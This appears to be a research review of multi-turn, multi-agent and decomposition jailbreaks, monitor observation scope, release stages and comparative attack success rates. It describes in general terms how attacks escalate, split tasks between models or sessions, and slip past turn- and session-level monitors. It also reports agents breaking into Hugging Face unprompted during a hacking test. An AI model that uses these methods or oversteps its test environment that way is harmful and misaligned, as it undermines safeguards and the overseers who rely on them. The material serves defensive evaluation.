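# Multi-turn, multi-agent and multi-tool jailbreaks, and how public release widens the attack surface

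## Jailbreaks, safeguards and public release

A safeguard is any measure against the misuse of an AI model, and a jailbreak is a way of getting past safeguards to obtain help the developer meant the model to refuse. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous collections of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, operate other programs. People keep getting past safeguards even as developers add more. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators at the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

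How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do and what the attacker could have done without it. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, contrasts a basic chatbot with a model that a company has connected to its databases and software. A jailbroken chatbot can only produce harmful text, but a jailbreak of the connected model may let an attacker steal data. The connections enlarge the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. Security researchers use the term "capability gain" for what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. The gain is close to zero if any search engine would have supplied the same answer.

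### The layers of protection

The first safeguard is refusal training. A model picks up its knowledge of chemistry or hacking in the initial phase of training, and a later phase teaches it which requests to refuse. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards answers that rate well. Developers then attack the model themselves and train it on the attacks that worked. This procedure is weak because it needs specific examples of failure to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch the attacks they know and attackers look for others.

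Jailbreaking began with single-turn attacks, which are made in one message. A well-known early example was DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), a prompt that tried to make ChatGPT ignore its safety rules. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why such prompts worked. First, training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Second, a model learns its general skills from a vast range of text but its refusals from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand a request in a form that the refusal training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on this account. Attackers soon replaced handwritten prompts with automated search. They also found universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole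 domain. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them when the company, which makes Claude, first committed to a standard of protection. Many leading models now resist most of the older published methods, but new ones keep appearing.

Because training alone had not stopped jailbreaks, developers added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, treats such checks as standard for the most capable models, on the grounds that a model may never be safe to use entirely on its own. Each check uses computing power and delays the answer, which limits how large a classifier can be.

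Developers also have to decide which requests the classifier should block. Anthropic, explaining the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or flags. False positives are an especially serious problem in cybersecurity, because a professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it ask for much the same help.

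Access limits address part of that problem by applying different safeguards to different users. Anthropic exempts some customers from its real-time classifiers where their work requires it, after its staff have reviewed the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. A key stolen from an exempt organisation could let an attacker avoid the classifiers, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

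The last layer is offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they have taken place. Because no user is waiting, it can use slower and more powerful classifiers than the ones that guard the model live. Staff can then ban an account or repair the live classifier, which Anthropic estimates often takes one to ten days, or weeks to months if the attack exposes a fundamental flaw. This does little against harm that takes an afternoon. It suits the threat Anthropic mainly had in mind, a would-be weapon maker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company concedes that its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

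Developers call this layering of safeguards defence-in-depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese placed one behind another, each with holes. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If the misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would pass all three. But a phrasing that hides the attacker's aim from the model may well hide it from the classifier too, and the true figure would then be much closer to one in ten.

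### What a monitor can see at once

A safeguard can act only on the information it receives. The smallest unit is a turn, which is one message and the model's reply. A session is one continuous conversation with its history, and a multi-turn attack spreads over several messages in one session. An agent is a model that acts in several steps towards a goal, usually with tools. When it needs outside software to run code, read a file or send a message, it issues a request known as a tool call. Several agents that exchange messages and divide up work form a multi-agent system. A monitor could inspect any of these messages and calls, but an attacker could also use them.

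*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, classifies monitors by observation scope, meaning how much they can inspect at once. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message, the reply and their immediate context. A session-level monitor has the full history of one conversation. A cross-session monitor can link several conversations and analyse them together.

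A whole session can reveal a purpose that no single turn shows. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which cake will serve twenty people, then how to stop balloons sagging overnight, and then for a text message that will keep her husband at the office until seven. Each turn looks ordinary or slightly odd by itself, but together they show that she is planning a surprise party. If she had used a different account for each question, only a monitor able to connect the accounts could have detected the plan. Attackers exploit the same limitation when they split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless and then combine the answers, a technique researchers call decomposition.

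The problem had turned up in practice by 2024. *Clio* (2024) presents a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns across large numbers of conversations. It helped uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts, so the tool could group them. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* adds that the tool only pointed to the cluster, and staff had to investigate to establish what the accounts were for. Spammers who repeat themselves are probably an easy case. Someone who varied the wording, or took half of the questions to another company's model, would leave far less evidence to link.

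Monitoring across sessions also reduces privacy, because enforcement is possible only if someone can trace the results to an account. Anthropic allows such tracing for its safety monitoring and restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff.

### Jailbreaks, planted instructions and agents that overstep

Reports of AI incidents often group together events that differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and works to get the help he wants. In an indirect prompt injection, the user may be innocent. A third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and an agent reads them and follows them against the user's interests. Sometimes an agent goes beyond its task without any attacker. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the largest public repository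 of AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. No one had jailbroken the agents or given them the idea, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

The remedies differ accordingly. Banning the account makes sense against a jailbreaker, but it would punish the victim of an injection. For agents that read untrusted material, Kumari relays Microsoft's advice to restrict what they can access, and recommends human approval for sensitive tasks. An agent that oversteps on its own calls for sandboxing, which limits how it can affect anything outside its assigned environment. Published figures also need careful reading, because even experts use the terms loosely. Bengio and colleagues, for example, apply "prompt injection" to any input designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, which includes ordinary jailbreaks.

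### The stages of release

A developer can release a model in stages, and each stage changes who attacks it and how the developer can respond. Early stages include red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack the system to find its weaknesses.

| Stage | Attackers and motives | Attempts | What attackers can reach | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and in-house red teams, looking for flaws | Limited by staff time | Whatever the company connects to the model | Watch everything, retrain, decide against release |
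| Trusted testers | Invited specialists, looking for flaws | Limited by time and headcount | Functions the developer opens to them | Repair before launch, or delay it |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers, for money and reputation | Many, aimed at a stated target | The system named in the bounty's rules | Patch with the finder's report in hand |
| Public app and programming interface | Anyone, including criminals and states | Very many, often automated | Every function on sale, such as web access, code execution or further training | Monitor, ban accounts, patch for all users at once, withdraw the model |
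| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Unlimited and out of sight | The model's internal parameters | Publish a better version, with no means of recalling the old one |

A developer can simply decide to keep a model entirely out of attackers' hands, but only before releasing it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Outside testers have less say. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before launch. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

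Bounties attract people whom no company would have thought to invite. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and estimated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top payment. According to Gleave, though, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

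The number of attempts jumps at public launch, and this alone can defeat a safeguard that looked adequate in testing. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rates developers report had been falling, yet attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 7%, and attackers who had a hundred tries would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are neither equal nor independent, because some requests fail every time and attackers learn from their failures, so the calculation shows only that more tries make success more likely, not by how much. An "attack success rate" therefore means little unless readers know whether it is the share of single attempts that worked or the share of harmful goals on which at least one attempt worked.

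Launch also exposes functions that a chat window lacks. A programming interface lets outside software send requests to the model, and attackers use it to automate their attacks. Some developers let customers train a closed model further through the same interface, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who used that service to remove the model's safety training. But the developer still runs the model on its own computers, so it can inspect the traffic and fix faults for every user.

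Publishing a model's weights, its numerical parameters, gives up nearly all of that control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers, and the developer receives no record of its use. The model keeps its refusal training, but users can easily remove it. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could alter all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tested to bypass their protections. Financial Times journalists did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The maker of the software they used says he did the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

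CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports test results from the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. One small Llama model scored 97 out of 100 on the group's test of refusals, and an altered copy scored about 3. Unaltered open-weight models did about as well as closed ones, so the danger lies in how people can alter them after release.

Altered copies are plentiful, with more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards in late September 2026. There is much less evidence of their use. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no sign of terrorist or extremist groups using the models.

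Publishing weights still has benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it gives researchers access to models they could never afford to train, lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and allows more people to look for faults. The report suggests judging each release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible, but warns that a series of small additions can add up to a large one. Some safeguards can also keep working after a model is downloaded. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resists later tampering about ten times better than defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities. Hosting sites can also take down altered models, which stops casual users but does little against anyone who has kept a copy.

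The effects also extend to closed models. According to the report, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a closed model's safeguards may prevent misuse of an ability for only about that long if open developers match it. Attackers can also study an open-weight model for as long as they like, unmonitored, to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

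## Attacks spread over one conversation

Each time a chatbot answers, it works from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. This lets users refine a question over several messages, but also lets attackers prepare a harmful request gradually. The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft published in 2024. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as gradually steering a harmless conversation towards a harmful answer. By the time the attacker makes the real request, the model may have accepted part of the reasoning behind it, or written material that makes a refusal less likely.

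Many safeguards work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly. In a Crescendo attack, no message has to do so until late in the conversation, and that message may look like a follow-up to something the model has already discussed. Even a session-level monitor will miss the attack unless it can recognise this gradual drift.

### Human red-teamers and automated attacks

In August 2024 Scale AI, which supplies training data and red-teaming to AI developers, had human red-teamers attack models with the strongest defences then available (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Over multi-turn conversations, the red-teamers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. They succeeded on more than 70% of the behaviours, while the reported success rates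 of automated single-turn attacks against the same defences were below 10%.

To compare automated attacks with human red-teamers, the researchers pooled six automated attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six worked. They also tested machine unlearning, a defence that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. The red-teamers recovered biosecurity knowledge from the unlearned models, so unlearning had not removed all of it.

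Scale published a data set of 537 of these jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six per jailbreak. The longest had 34, according to *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger collection of multi-turn attacks. Scale withheld the models' answers and any jailbreaks that might contain sensitive information. Before the release, it told the creators of the defences what it had found.

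The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that conversations work better than single messages. It set skilled people, who could read each reply before deciding what to write next, against programs limited to single-turn attacks. *M2S* (2025) points out that human multi-turn jailbreaks take a great deal of expert labour, while automated single-turn attacks take little effort to run in bulk. An attacker could probably run far more than six automated attacks for what an expert's afternoon would cost. But a single automated attack may work through many candidate prompts, so counting the six attacks as six tries would also be misleading. The 70% figure combines the effects of human skill, feedback, conversation length and persistence, and separating them would take a different experiment. It does show that a single-digit success rate for automated attacks did not predict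 how those defences would fare against a determined person.

### Cisco's paired tests

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at the networking and security company Cisco automated both kinds of attack and tested them on eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also ran conversations in which an attacker model adapted its messages. Another model judged whether the attacks succeeded. In the table below, rank 1 is the most resistant model.

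| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Single-turn rank | Multi-turn rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% | 5 | 1 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 1 (tied) | 2 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 1 (tied) | 4 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 7 | 5 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 4 | 6 |
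| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 8 | 8 |

The average rate rose from 13% to 64%. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's good multi-turn result to Google's emphasis on safety. Another explanation is that Gemma-3-1B-IT has only about a billion parameters. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation, or fail to produce an answer that a judge would count as harmful. If so, the same training would not protect a larger model equally well.

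In Cisco's tests, the success of an attack depended more on the model than on the style of attack. Cisco tried five conversational styles, and success rates against any one model varied by at most 16 percentage points across them. For any one style, the gap between the most and least resistant models was at least 56 points. Blocking a single style would probably help a defender little.

Anyone who downloads these models can strip out the refusal training, which is easier than jailbreaking them through conversation. The multi-turn rates matter more to a company that builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model, because its customers can't alter the weights but can send the chatbot as many messages as the company allows.

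*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) extended the tests to 15 closed models in May 2026, using 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The ranking changed far more than in the earlier tests, and for some models the success rate fell when the attacks spread over several turns.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
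| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other four Claude models had multi-turn rates between 13.0% and 16.2%, and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 had rates of 12.2% and 12.6%. Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts better than all three Nova models but was more vulnerable than all three in conversation. Nova 2 Lite was the least vulnerable of the 15 models to multi-turn attacks, although it was the fourth most vulnerable to single prompts. A company that chose between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite by their single-turn rates would have picked Gemini, which failed over nine times as often in conversation.

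Small differences in these figures mean little. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, which gives a margin of error of roughly three percentage points at a success rate of 12%. Six of the models had rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, which are too close together to rank. The real margin is probably wider, because each conversation contained about five attacks, and these are likely to succeed or fail together. Because there were several attacks per conversation, the share of conversations with at least one successful attack would also normally be higher than the rates in the table.

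The difference between a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates doesn't measure the effect of spreading an attack over several turns. Having more turns can't make a competent attacker weaker, because he can always open with the single prompt that works best. Yet Nova's measured rate fell from 64% in the single-turn test to 29% in the multi-turn test, so the tests must differ in something besides the number of turns. Cisco's team had chosen its prompts partly for their high success rates, so the single-turn test may have contained some that Nova was especially bad at refusing. Conley and Chang describe their results as comparative rather than causal. A defender who wants one number per model should take the higher of the two rates, since attackers will use whichever method works.

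A cleaner comparison in the 2026 study involves Grok 4.1 Fast, which can reason through a problem before answering. Developers can turn this reasoning on or off. Under the same test, turning it on lowered the multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-turn rate from 34.2% to 24.0%. Someone who turned reasoning off to save time or money might not know that this made the model much easier to jailbreak.

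Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI security products. It used one of them to run the 2025 tests, and it says in its report on those tests that it aims to inform readers about the value of professional security products. Cisco also warns in the report that anyone repeating the tests might get different results. OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-OSS-20b provides a partial check. The model refused between 96% and 98% of jailbreak attempts, which Cisco considers roughly consistent with its single-turn rate of 6.4%, but this is little help in checking the multi-turn rate of 39.7%. The 2026 tests left out the content filters and instructions that a finished product would normally add, so the rates describe the models rather than the services people use.

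### The resampling objection

A conversation gives an attacker several chances to succeed, so it is unfair to compare a ten-message conversation with a single message. *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* makes this objection and argues that multi-turn attacks do about as well as repeated single-turn attempts. On this view, what looks like gradual manipulation is mostly resampling, or drawing new answers until the model gives a harmful one.

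Simple arithmetic makes the objection plausible. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A prompt that works 5% of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of working at least once in 20 tries.

By the same formula, between seven and eight independent tries at the average single-turn rate would match the average multi-turn rate for the eight open-weight models in Cisco's results. Gemini 3 Pro would need about seven tries, and GPT-5.4 about ten. An attacker could easily send that many with a simple program. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn rates might understate the danger, because models don't always give the same answer and an attacker could repeat a prompt until it worked.

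But the formula assumes that tries are independent, which they rarely are. The 5% might be an average over very different requests. In the extreme case, the model always complies with one request in 20 and always refuses the rest, so the success rate stays at 5% however many times the attacker tries. In a milder case, half of the requests never work and the other half work 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed on only 44% of requests. Any variation between requests pulls the result below the formula's 64%, as long as the attacker only repeats the same request.

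An attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts. He may also do worse, since 19 refused requests from one account may lead the developer to review it. An attacker who uses conversations can also start again. Suppose a five-message conversation succeeds 25% of the time. Four such conversations use 20 messages and, if independent, succeed at least once 68% of the time, hardly better than the 64% from 20 single messages. Only tests that give both methods the same budget can therefore show whether conversations have any real advantage.

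Data from ordinary users give the objection some indirect support. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than other conversations on a wide range of measures. As newer models appeared, their toxic answers became less common while users kept trying at about the same rate. This is good evidence that most jailbreakers aren't becoming more sophisticated, but weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, because a few skilled attackers would barely affect the averages. Low complexity also doesn't rule out multi-turn attacks, since a long conversation can consist entirely of simple messages.

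### Tests with fixed budgets

*MT-JailBench* shows how much the budget can matter. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different AI judges agreed. The table gives the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

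| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first, although its success rate hardly changed. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it could no longer restart, which suggests that much of its original result came from a longer search. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate held up well under the limited budget but fell sharply under stricter judging, apparently because its own judge had counted many answers as successes that the other judges rated as not harmful enough. With both controls applied, X-Teaming was the most successful attack on GPT-5, a newer and more resistant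 model, at 25.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of using extra attempts. The first was to draw up a pool of different strategies in advance and use a new one in each run. The second was to keep a single strategy and rely on chance variation between runs. Both eventually reached similar success rates, but the single-strategy method reached them sooner. This gives the resampling view some support, since repeated draws could replace much of the planning. But each draw was a whole conversation, and the main experiments compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, so they don't show whether repeated single messages would have worked as well.

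*SoK*, the 2026 review of 45 multi-turn methods by Li and colleagues (a different team from Scale's), examines more directly what conversation adds. It sorts attacks by how the attacker organises the harmful aim. In a dialogue-escalation attack, earlier messages change how the model interprets later ones. In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal but revises the approach, often in response to the model's replies. In trajectory branching, the attacker tries several versions of a conversation and uses what happens in one to guide the others. Session splitting is decomposition across separate sessions.

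An attack can belong to more than one category. Crescendo combines escalation with refinement, and the review classifies Scale's human jailbreaks as escalation, refinement and branching. The branching is another reason to doubt that Scale's people and machines had equal budgets, because a person who can abandon one line of conversation and try another is also running a search. Assigning the categories takes some judgement, and the two reviewers at first disagreed about five of the 45 methods. The categories matter to defenders because they affect how much data a monitor needs. The full history of one session will often expose escalation and refinement, but detecting the other two types requires linking conversations.

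The review's experiments cover only escalation and refinement, for which Li and colleagues could find software that allowed controlled tests. In one experiment they made the same harmful requests directly, by retrying up to ten times with slight rewording after each refusal, and through an organised escalation of up to ten turns. The last column below shows the calculated success rate for ten independent tries if each were as likely to succeed as the direct request.

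| Target model | Direct request | Up to ten retries | Organised escalation | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | More than 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Retrying raised the success rate by two to six percentage points, and organised escalation raised it far more. This is strong evidence against the idea that long conversations work merely because of their length or the attacker's persistence. The results also show that treating retries as independent can greatly overestimate their success. On GPT-4o, ten independent tries would have succeeded 72% of the time, but the actual retries reached 18%.

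The experiment doesn't refute the resampling objection, however, because the retries took place within one conversation. The model's earlier refusals were still in its context and may have made it more likely to refuse again. An attacker who opens a fresh conversation for each try avoids this problem. If fresh tries are almost independent, they could match organised escalation, since the last two columns of the table are close for three of the four models. If they behave like the retries, escalation has a large advantage. The dispute depends on where fresh tries fall between these extremes, which neither *MT-JailBench* nor the experiments in *SoK* measured.

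The choice of judge is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues used the same single judge for all three methods, so the comparison between them is fair, but escalation's advantage might shrink under stricter judging. The organised escalation in this experiment was Foot-in-the-Door, the attack that lost most of its success when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree.

A further experiment on seven models kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the preparatory questions. Steadily increasing their severity worked at least as well as the alternatives on every model, though on three models it only tied with one of them. On Llama-3, it succeeded for 82% of the final requests, compared with 48% for a random order and 46% for a conversation that stayed mild throughout. The test used only 50 final requests, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

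Adapting to the target also seems to help. With the same number of turns and retries, an attack that followed a fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4o, while a version in which AI agents revised the plan succeeded on 82%. The success rate also rose on the other three models tested, including from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. However, the limits on turns and retries covered only exchanges with the target. The more adaptive versions also had more resources for planning, which matters when a model carries out the attack.

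*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough to recover the progress of a successful attack. The attacker may still have needed the other messages to find the ones that worked.

### Measuring both kinds of persistence

The two explanations call for different defences. If attackers succeed mainly by repeating themselves, they accumulate refused requests, and a developer can slow down or ban accounts that have too many. Lowering the success rate of a single try also helps. If training cuts it from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of success in 20 independent tries falls from 64% to 40%. But an organised conversation may produce few refusals, in which case the defender needs a monitor that follows the whole session. Li and colleagues point out that such a monitor can update its risk estimate after each message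 and trigger a review once the evidence passes a set threshold.

To find out which defence a model needs, testers could give three attackers the same harmful goals and the same number of messages. One would send each message in a fresh session, another would keep retrying within a single session, and the third would build up an organised conversation. The same judges should score all three, and at least some tests should let the third attacker use some of its messages to start over. The single messages should be the best available, since comparing conversation with crude direct requests would exaggerate its advantage. Most important, testers should report the share of goals achieved after different numbers of messages. Song and colleagues do something similar by reporting success within one, five and ten tries, which shows how quickly success rises with more attempts.

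Single-turn tests remain useful because they cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but they can't replace multi-turn tests. AILuminate, a widely used benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts, tests only single messages. Song and colleagues found that some categories of harm that looked safe in single-turn tests were much easier to elicit over several turns, so a single-turn benchmark may miss whole categories where a model is weak.

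Conley and Chang propose that companies review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, a rule that would have flagged eight of their 15 models. The rule would flag a model like Gemini 3 Pro, but not one that failed 80% of the time in both tests. A company deciding whether to release a model would also need a limit on each rate, set for a specific number of attacker tries.

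## Tasks split between separate conversations and models

A monitor that follows a whole conversation can still miss decomposition, because the attacker can request each part of the task in a new session or take some parts to another company's model. Decomposition also doesn't fit neatly under jailbreaking, because the developer meant the model to give each answer, even though the answers together provide help it was meant to refuse.

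### A capable model and a compliant one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to two models. One is a leading commercial model that is very capable but refuses harmful requests. The other is a weak open-weight model that will attempt almost anything but does it badly. Neither model is much use to the attacker on its own. But many harmful tasks consist mostly of difficult, innocent work, plus a harmful part that takes little skill, so the attacker can give the innocent work to the capable model and the harmful part to the weak one.

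The researchers tried this on four kinds of task. They divided the work themselves for programs with a deliberate security flaw and for explicit images. They let the weak model divide it for hacking scripts and for tweets meant to turn particular people against a politician. In those cases, the weak model proposed related but harmless tasks, then used the capable model's solutions as a guide.

The table gives some of the results. For each model working alone, it shows the better rate from two methods, doing the whole task at once and doing both parts itself. DALL-E 3 used only the first method because its editing function wasn't available at the time.

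| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Capable model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 42.7% |
| Flawed programs | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% (Claude 3 Opus) | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0% | 0% (DALL-E 3) | 30.0% |
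| Explicit images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.0% | 1.0% (DALL-E 3) | 54.0% |

Splitting the task achieved little by itself. Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3% of the time when it did both parts, so most of its gain came from Claude's better programming. The weak model also had to be capable enough to use Claude's code. Llama 2 13B succeeded only 4% of the time with Claude 3 Opus, perhaps because it couldn't alter the program without breaking it.

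The evidence is stronger for the image task than for the code and tweet tasks. The researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced them, but they used GPT-4 to judge the code. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the Twitter users, so the tweet experiment shows little about whether real people would have changed their minds.

These models and the success rates measured on them are long out of date, but the argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on any flaw in the capable model. Claude and DALL-E 3 received only harmless requests, so stricter refusal of harmful ones would have made no difference. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep reassessing a model after its release, since every new model creates new combinations. A company's model could become more dangerous without any change to it, because someone else had released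 a model that worked better in combination with it.

### Harder questions and stronger partners

The 2024 study left open whether decomposition gave attackers anything they couldn't get more simply. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) noted that newer models such as GPT-4o didn't refuse the earlier study's example tasks, and that the study hadn't compared decomposition with established jailbreaks. They built a test of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and capable models without such training could answer. Only about 1% of the questions they generated met all three conditions. Each attack could use up to twelve messages to the target model per question.

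| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Better of two decomposition methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, and on most of these models the jailbreaks did about as well as decomposition. On GPT-5, however, the best jailbreak scored 18.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options, because refusals counted as wrong answers. Decomposition still reached about 50%. OpenAI had made GPT-5 much harder to jailbreak in the usual ways, but the model still answered nearly half of the harmless-looking fragments.

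The attacker's own model in these tests was Qwen2.5-7B, which did little better than guessing on its own. Stronger attacker models had less to gain from help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, while Gemini 2.5's help added about 12 points.

Once an open model becomes good enough, adding a closed model no longer helps it answer a fixed set of questions. Jones and colleagues had instead expected the danger of combining models to grow as both improved. Combining them remains dangerous for tasks that open models can't yet do alone, and those tasks get harder over time.

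The method also works with agents. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, direct agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2 through difficult hacking exercises. Each agent knew only its own part. The open model solved none of the exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. Attackers had already divided up a real intrusion in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code.

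### Measuring what leaks

If no single answer breaks the rules, counting the answers that do will miss the harm. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the attacker learns. Take a dangerous question with a known correct answer. Before the attack, the attacker thinks that answer is correct with probability p₀. After questioning the model, he thinks so with probability p₁. The "impermissible information leakage" is

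p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

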